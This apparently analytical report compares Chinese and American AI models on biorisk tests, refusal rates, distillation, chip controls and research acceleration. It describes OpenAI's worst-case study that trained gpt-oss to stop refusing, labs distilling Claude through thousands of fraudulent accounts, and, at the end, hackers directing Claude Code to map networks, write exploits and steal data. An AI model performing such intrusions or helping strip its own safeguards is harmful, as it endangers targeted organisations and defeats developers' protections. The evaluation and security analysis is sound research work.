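Researchers can measure hacking skill by letting a model attack a simulated network. No equivalent test is safe for biological weapons, so researchers rely on substitutes such as written questions, computer-based tasks, counts of refusals and a few trials with beginners. On the written questions, the best Chinese models now score far above human experts and fairly close to the best American models. It is much less clear how much the models would help someone with no training.

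### What the tests measure

Many of the tests come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology.

| Type of test | Example | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | World-Class Biology, 96 open questions | The model can explain rare, advanced biology | Whether anyone could act on the explanation |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | The model can work out why an experiment failed | Whether a beginner could follow the advice |
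| Computer-based tasks | ABC-Bench | The model can do some technical work itself | Whether the result would hold up in a laboratory |
| Willingness to answer | BioTIER, 542 requests | The model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones | Whether its answers are correct |
| Trials with people | Beginners with and without AI | AI changes what ordinary people achieve | What an unusually able or determined person could do |

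Each VCT question usually lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct one and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 times with four statements and once in 1,024 times with ten, so a score of 50% is far above chance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

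The experts can also do laboratory work, which this test doesn't measure, so a model that beats them on it is not a better virologist than they are.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its open model, gpt-oss, and wanted to know how much the model would add to what Chinese open models already offered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

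They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it on biology questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print. It was slightly better than R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but worse than human experts. On long written answers, it was not clearly better or worse than any of the three Chinese models. It clearly beat all three only on a new troubleshooting test, built from protocols that experts had used but never put online.

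SecureBio ran four further tests, including the VCT. On average, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so R1-0528, a Chinese open model released the following month, was only a few points behind it on these tests. However, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model in biology. In July, the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability, its term for a model that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

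Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open weights but did not substantially advance them. They gave the extra training only to their own model, so the study understates what an attacker could get from the Chinese models. This supports OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, because it would add less if the rival models were stronger, but it also means the total risk from open-weight models may be higher than the study suggests.

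OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data was not reduced in this way. Removing some of the relevant data seems to achieve little when a model can learn the same things from the rest. This result is also relevant to Moonshot's later attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill by removing training data.

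### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese institution, also tested 18 models available by July 10, 2025 for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight were Chinese, nine American and one French. They included DeepSeek-R1-0528, several Qwen models, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini.

The laboratory uses two thresholds. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or deployed until its risks are reduced. In biology and chemistry, the researchers tested the models' hazardous knowledge, their tendency to refuse, and their ability to spot mistakes in biological protocols.

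No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models, Chinese and American, were already in the yellow zone, though it did not establish that they were. It called for more detailed work on how an attack might happen. All 18 models predate GPT-5, so the results describe an earlier generation.

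Still, a Chinese laboratory found more cause for concern in biology than in hacking, and American companies were reaching a similar judgment about their own models at the time.

### Kimi K2.5 and the models after it

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. An independent safety evaluation found that its dual-use ability, meaning skill that could serve legitimate research or weapons work, was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer dangerous requests than those models. The two American models were at most about two months old when it was released, which suggests a shorter lag than most estimates for hacking. But the results could also be similar because the tests don't separate strong models well.

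Results for newer Chinese models point to the same problem. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with 12 others, eight of them Chinese. The company ran every model three times on four of SecureBio's question sets.

| Test | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Highest Chinese score | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
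| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| VCT, questions without images | 21.1% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 60.0% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 61.0% |

The expert scores are approximate, and on some tests the experts answered only questions matched to their fields, but the models' lead is too large for these factors alone to explain. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had placed eight months behind the American frontier overall, scored 52.0% on the VCT questions, about two and a half times the experts' score.

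The order of the models is less reliable. Beam came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but only one point separated the top five. The test has only 100 questions, so a score of 61% has a standard error of almost five points from the choice of questions alone. On the VCT, Kimi K3 scored the same as its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, although it is a much stronger model overall. Either Moonshot's improvements did not extend to virology, or the test has become poor at detecting them.

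Reflection AI also ran two computer-based tasks from ABC-Bench. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed every scored attempt on the easier one. On the harder one, Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. Scores varied more on this task than on most of the question sets, so such tasks may distinguish strong models better. But each task had only ten items, AI models graded the harder one, and no one checked the results in a laboratory.

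### How often the models refuse

Kimi K2.5's low refusal rate is easier to confirm than its ability. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 542 requests written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some touch on sensitive subjects.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* measured how often 52 models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Kimi K2.5's rate was in the low range, and no open-weight model refused even half of the requests.

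Reflection AI later measured higher refusal rates for some American open models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the eight Chinese models refused more than 35.9%. The gpt-oss result is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's statement, because that model had been available since August 2025. SecureBio may have left it out, or the two organizations may have counted refusals differently.

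A developer can block dangerous requests and still help scientists. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, and the 12 other models answered between 97.7% and 100%. When Google added filters to Gemini 3.1 Pro's service, refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30%, and the model answered just as many harmless ones. Filters like these can't protect an openly released model, but the Chinese models' low refusal rates also reflect how little their developers trained them to refuse.

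Refusal rates can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong. But when SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench, the model partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one task but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

SecureBio argues that the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This is right for any help that an open model can give equally well, but too strong for help that only the best closed models can give. The tests can't establish how much help only those closed models can give.

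American developers treat the danger as real. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with a basic technical background pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but still took precautions. If companies can reach different conclusions about broadly similar capabilities, a Chinese model's test scores won't settle whether it has crossed a threshold.

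### What happened when beginners used AI

A trial with people comes closest to measuring how much AI models would help someone make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned beginners to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of virology-related laboratory tasks. They decided in advance that their main measure of success would be whether a participant completed three core tasks.

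Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference, but the result is also consistent with AI more than doubling a beginner's chance of success. The study would have needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

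People with AI had slightly higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group completed one basic laboratory task, a statistically significant difference. This is modest evidence on its own, because with four tasks to compare, the chance of at least one such result is almost 19% even if AI has no effect, assuming the tasks are independent. The study also used models from mid-2025, before Kimi K2.5 and other 2026 models were released.

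At least in principle, beginners with AI can do much more on a computer than at a laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 beginners worked on several tests that developers give to models. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. The study isolates help with knowledge and planning, so it complements the laboratory trial but does not replace it.

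Reflection AI ran the only one of these trials that involved a recent Chinese model. Ten people without scientific training used Kimi K3 and ten used an early version of Beam. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous historical virus, and none did any laboratory work. A specialist then scored the plans.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group averaged 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the difference between the groups would be very small.

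Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps beginners. The trial can't support this, because it had no comparison group working without AI. If people without AI would all have scored zero, AI may have greatly helped the person who scored 56. But that person may also have been unusually capable or lucky. With only one success among ten people, the true success rate is very uncertain, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which completed an attack in one of ten runs.

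Averages may be the wrong measure, since a biological attack needs only one capable group. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers have been falsely reassured by the idea that weapons work requires hands-on knowledge that text can't convey. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb, which shows that a determined individual can sometimes learn difficult practical skills alone. The case is weaker evidence about biology, where the work is different, and about AI, which the attacker didn't have. The laboratory trial suggests that a lack of hands-on skill is still a serious obstacle for most people, but it provides little evidence about the exceptions.

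Reflection AI also used the trial with Kimi K3 to help judge whether Beam would add to the risk from existing open models, and decided that it would not. That is a reasonable test for one release, but Wallace and colleagues had warned about relying on it alone. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level even if none of them looked like a significant step.

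### Can the lag be measured in months?

No one can yet estimate the lag in biology as reliably as the lag in hacking. SecureBio says closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, but it gives no method. The figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for general ability in early 2026 and may come from there. SaferAI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was no more precise than "a few months".

Comparing published scores shows why the question is difficult. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Reflection AI's results for Kimi K3 cover three of the same tests.

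| Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 47.9% |

Kimi K3 scored higher on the molecular biology test than GPT-5.5 had three months earlier, but still scored lower on the other two tests. Differences of a few points mean little, because the two organizations used different graders for World-Class Biology and Reflection AI used a version of the pathogen test that didn't exist in April.

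A bigger problem is that the measured lag between the models depends on how the grader treats refusals. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, refused about 16% of the World-Class Biology questions and answered 56.2% of the rest correctly. Kimi K3 still hadn't matched that score seven months later. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.2's score falls to about 47%, level with Kimi K3, which means Kimi K3 matched it about seven months late.

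The American scores have also stopped rising steadily. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 scored no higher than GPT-5.2 had four months earlier, excluding refusals. When scores are flat, there is no clear date from which to measure a Chinese model's lag.

SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines scores from its tests using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If enough Chinese and American models were tested under identical conditions, an analyst could fit trend lines to the scores and estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in biological knowledge. On current evidence, the lag is probably a few months at most on many question sets and possibly longer for rare expert knowledge.

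Such a figure would still differ from the one for hacking. AISI can watch a model complete a simulated attack from start to finish, so it can date when models gained that ability. No trial has established that any model, Chinese or American, gives a beginner enough help to produce a biological weapon, so there is no date for the leader from which to measure the follower's delay.

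## Distillation and chips: how capabilities spread and whether the gap will last

Chinese developers have been matching the hacking skill of American models within about four to seven months, with far less computing power. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how they catch up. They can read published research, hire people who know the methods, find cheaper ways to train, copy American models' answers and obtain American chips. The US government can restrict the chips and, to some extent, the copying, but it has much less influence over the rest.

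### Papers, people and cheaper training

A lab that is catching up has an easier job than the leading lab because it already knows what is possible and can often read how someone else did it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that American researchers recognize genuine innovations in Chinese labs' papers and technical reports. Chinese labs also learn from each other. DeepSeek published a method called sparse attention, and Z.ai adopted it.

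Skilled people know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed or how to keep a large training run stable. A researcher who moves from an American lab to a Chinese one could save the new employer months of work. This effect is hard to measure, and Chan doesn't name it among the likely reasons for China's progress.

Cheaper methods are easier to assess. Chan describes three that Chinese labs have pursued, largely because they are short of chips:

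- **Mixture of experts.** The model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it has 1,000 billion parameters and uses 50 billion at a time, it does about a twentieth of the arithmetic.
- **Sparse attention.** A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. If each token is compared with at most 2,000 others, the total falls to about 200 million, plus the cost of choosing them.
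- **Quantization.** The developer stores each parameter less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters, although very low precision can make the model worse.

Efficient methods let a follower do more with its chips, but American companies use the same methods. Efficiency therefore closes the gap only if the follower is better at it than the leader.

### How distillation works

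Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company distills a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

The company first needs access to the stronger model, the teacher. It then sends a large number of prompts that concentrate on the skills it wants and collects the answers. It can discard the bad ones, for instance by running the teacher's code to see whether it works. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers that remain. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training reduces

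loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 90% adds 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's tokens a low probability.

A developer can also use the teacher model to write training problems or grade the student model's answers. In both cases the student learns from its own attempts, as in other reinforcement learning, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher.

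### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a minimum number of exchanges with Claude for each lab.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
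| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | tool use, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | programming and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

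According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training data for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with these labs and used the same post to argue for tighter chip controls.

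Chan notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which makes the general charge more credible. It is less clear whether the practice is illegal. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice, and Anthropic later asked for legislation clarifying that such campaigns are illegal.

It's hard to tell from the counts how much the labs gained. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total 300 million tokens and MiniMax's 26 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so copied answers can't have replaced most of the training data. But they could have mattered in post-training, where a small set of good examples can greatly change a model's behavior.

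The volume of copying is also a poor guide to which company has the best model. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but the Chinese models that came closest to the American frontier in hacking were from Moonshot and Z.ai, and Anthropic didn't name Z.ai in February. This fits Chan's view that distillation is a serious problem but can improve a model only so much.

### Did filtered answers hold back Kimi K3?

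A model trained on a teacher model's answers can learn from them only what they contain. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that filtered answers explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. Claude's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so a dataset collected through ordinary accounts would contain few good exploits.

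Exploit writing would probably transfer badly even without filters. A recorded solution shows only the path the teacher took, so a student that makes a mistake at step 5 has no example of how to recover. This matters little when a model is explaining a fact, but writing an exploit requires it to get dozens of dependent steps right.

The filtering explanation fits Kimi K3's results, but so do others, and three comparisons count against relying on it heavily.

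Kimi K3 came close to GPT-5.5 on biology questions, even though American companies also filter dangerous biology requests. This is a weak objection, because a model can learn much of that biology from textbooks and papers.

GPT-5.4 mini is a more useful comparison. It only matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's hard hacking challenges, even though OpenAI could train it on unfiltered answers from its own models. Weaker models may simply do much worse on hard hacking tasks, whoever makes them.

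Z.ai and Moonshot each gave their next model more practice in post-training, and each more than doubled its exploit-writing score. If filtered data did hold Kimi K3 back, Moonshot overcame the problem in only about three months.

A test would train two copies of the same model, one on filtered answers and one on unfiltered answers, and compare the exploits they write. Until someone publishes one, filtering is a plausible partial cause. It is also weak protection, because a model can learn through practice what the copied answers leave out.

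### The case for chip limits

Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) argues that a lack of computing power is the main thing keeping China behind. Developers need chips to train models, serve customers and run experiments. A company with more chips can test more ideas and so find more of the efficient methods that might otherwise make up for a shortage.

According to an analysis of company plans cited in the essay, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. One study cited in the essay estimates that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

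The gap in models seems surprisingly small given how large the gap in chips is. Anthropic attributes this to distillation and to chips that Chinese labs get despite export controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was possible because the law then covered chip sales but not remote use.

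The research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver about 1.25 million AI chips in 2026, most of them considerably weaker than Nvidia's best. The smuggled chips may therefore provide more computing power than a year of the two companies' output.

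This supports Anthropic's claim that the controls have been leaky. It doesn't establish that closing the leaks would produce a large American lead, because Chinese labs would keep the chips they already have and could rely more on their other methods of catching up.

### Doubts about the controls

Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese labs but thinks they are "unlikely to halt" progress in the long run and may speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41% of it. Chinese chip manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

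The 41% and Anthropic's 4% are compatible. The 41% is a share of sales inside China, where Nvidia can sell little, while the 4% compares Huawei's computing power with that of everything Nvidia makes for the world. China is replacing American chips at home while the total computing power available to it falls further behind.

Money is another constraint that Washington doesn't control. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would probably have less computing power than their American rivals, so some of the lag people attribute to the controls may have happened anyway.

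Chip limits could also make misuse worse. A shortage of chips may weaken a Chinese model but also make its developer more likely to publish the weights so that others can host it, as Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 suggests.

### US chip rules in December 2026

The US has both loosened and tightened its chip export policy this year. The government approved some sales to China of the H200, a powerful older-generation Nvidia chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals. But few chips had arrived by the summer. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*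 (2026) reports the same testimony.

In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap that Anthropic had complained about. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It took effect on November 19. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes:

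- A license is now necessary for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

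Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department considers those five countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for passing chips on. Data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled because of the rule.

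The rule does nothing about chips already in China, and its effect depends on how well data centers check who their customers are. A separate rule would extend BIS's restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until January 10, 2027.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and use overseas data centers mainly to run finished models. Any model that a Chinese lab finishes training on rented chips before mid-February could still come out in the spring, so the lag in early 2027 will be weak evidence of whether the rule works.

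### AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The other big uncertainty is whether the American companies are about to widen their lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

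The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

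METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the assessment harder to check. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks a rival could gain a lot just from reading about its work.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research effort. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

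1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If both contributed equally before and the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. To triple it with the same chips, labor has to increase ninefold.
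3. Each further improvement is harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase in labor, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

In the same model, a follower with as much labor as the leader but one-eleventh of the computing power would find new methods at only 30% of the leader's rate (1/√11). If AI does most of the labor, a shortage of chips reduces labor too, and the rate could fall as low as 9%. Chinese labs have clearly not been falling behind that fast. Either they get many of their ideas from elsewhere, or they have more computing power than the official limits imply, or experiments matter less than they do in the model.

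### Has the acceleration widened the gap yet?

A simple calculation can check this. Suppose a follower was 4.5 months behind in October 2025, when the leader doubled its pace, and the follower kept its old pace. The measured lag would stay at 4.5 months for the next 4.5 months, because the follower would still be passing levels the leader had reached at the old pace. After that, the lag would grow by half a month every month and reach 8.25 months by October 2026. If the leader's pace had risen only 1.4 times, the lag would reach 6.6 months by then.

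Nothing like this happened in hacking, where AISI's estimates of the lag fell from a range of six to ten months in 2025 to about four and a half months in October 2026. METR's finding concerns general ability at one company, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Chinese developers sped up as well.

Chinese labs may also have used AI to speed up their research. Z.ai had AI agents build many of the practice tasks for GLM-5.3, and Anthropic says Chinese labs use American models as research tools. If publicly available models account for much of the speedup in research, a follower gets the benefit a few months after the leader, and the lag can stay about the same. If the speedup depends on unreleased models and enormous amounts of computing power, the lag should start to grow.

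### What a lag of 4.5 months is worth

Even a constant lag means more when progress is faster. Like Lyptus Research, METR measures time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A lag of L months then corresponds to a factor of 2^(L/3.6) in task length. For 4.5 months,

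2^(4.5/3.6) = 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4

If the leader can handle tasks of 24 hours, the follower can handle tasks of about ten.

| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months | Factor if they double every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.2 |
| 24 months | 102 | 10 |

The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's time horizons and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would mean that horizons grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 in 4.5 months. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that affected both countries' models equally would not change the ratio between their horizons.

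It is harder to say whether a factor of 2.4 is a big difference, because the same factor can represent a large or a small difference in ability depending on the task lengths involved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

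Results from work inside companies also differ from test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For hacking, the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus Research found earlier this year is a better guide than METR's figure for software. The Lyptus figure gives a factor of 1.7.

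### Unreleased models

Counting from release dates leaves out the time that each developer has a model to itself. Allowing for that,

true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

For example, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits and was announced four months later. But Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about two months before announcing it, so the true lag was about six months, minus however long Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before announcing it.

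The lag between public models underestimates the real one if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, which seems likely at the moment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when its unreleased models are included. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate.

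Holding a model back also makes it harder to copy. A reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts can't query a model that Anthropic hasn't released, but Anthropic's researchers can use it to build the next model. If companies keep their best models internal for longer, the true lag could grow while the lag between public models stays the same or shrinks.

The true lag also determines how much time the developer has to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else can exploit them.

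### Forecasts of the gap

In a May 2026 essay, Anthropic forecast that the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. Otherwise, it forecast that Chinese models would be only a few months behind. According to the essay, executives at leading Chinese labs have said they worry about falling further behind for lack of chips.

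Forecasts of faster AI research also suggest that the gap will widen, at least when measured by the true lag. Cotra wrote on November 6 that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year, though the estimates behind it are very uncertain. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. If that happens, and the work depends on chips that only American companies have in sufficient numbers, the gap should widen.

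Chan, however, expected in April that more and better Chinese chips would let China's AI industry keep progressing despite the controls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027, a forecast that also assumes followers will keep up reasonably well.

Anthropic's forecast requires Chinese progress to be much slower than American progress. If the lag is 4.5 months when the new chip rule takes full effect in mid-February 2027, and American progress continues at a constant pace, Chinese progress would have to average two-thirds of the American pace for the lag to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, and about 13% for it to reach 24 months. A 12-month lag is possible if the rule works and distillation becomes harder. A 24-month lag probably requires American companies to speed up much more in a way that Chinese labs can't copy.

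A lag of four to eight months through 2027 therefore seems most likely, with more room to grow than to shrink. Even if Chinese progress slowed, Chinese models would reach the abilities American models already have only a little later. If the chip rule halved the pace of Chinese progress from mid-February, an open-weight model that would otherwise have matched GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skill around the start of April 2027 would do so in mid-May.

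## Three security incidents that crossed borders

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group of hackers in China using American models. Hackers who can do this don't have to wait for Chinese models to catch up. In July 2026, an American company used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American models. In another incident that month, hackers outside Taiwan used AI agents against its government.

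### Claude and the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

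The hackers had written software that ran several copies of Claude at once and kept track of their results. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. People approved the main decisions, such as whether to start an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

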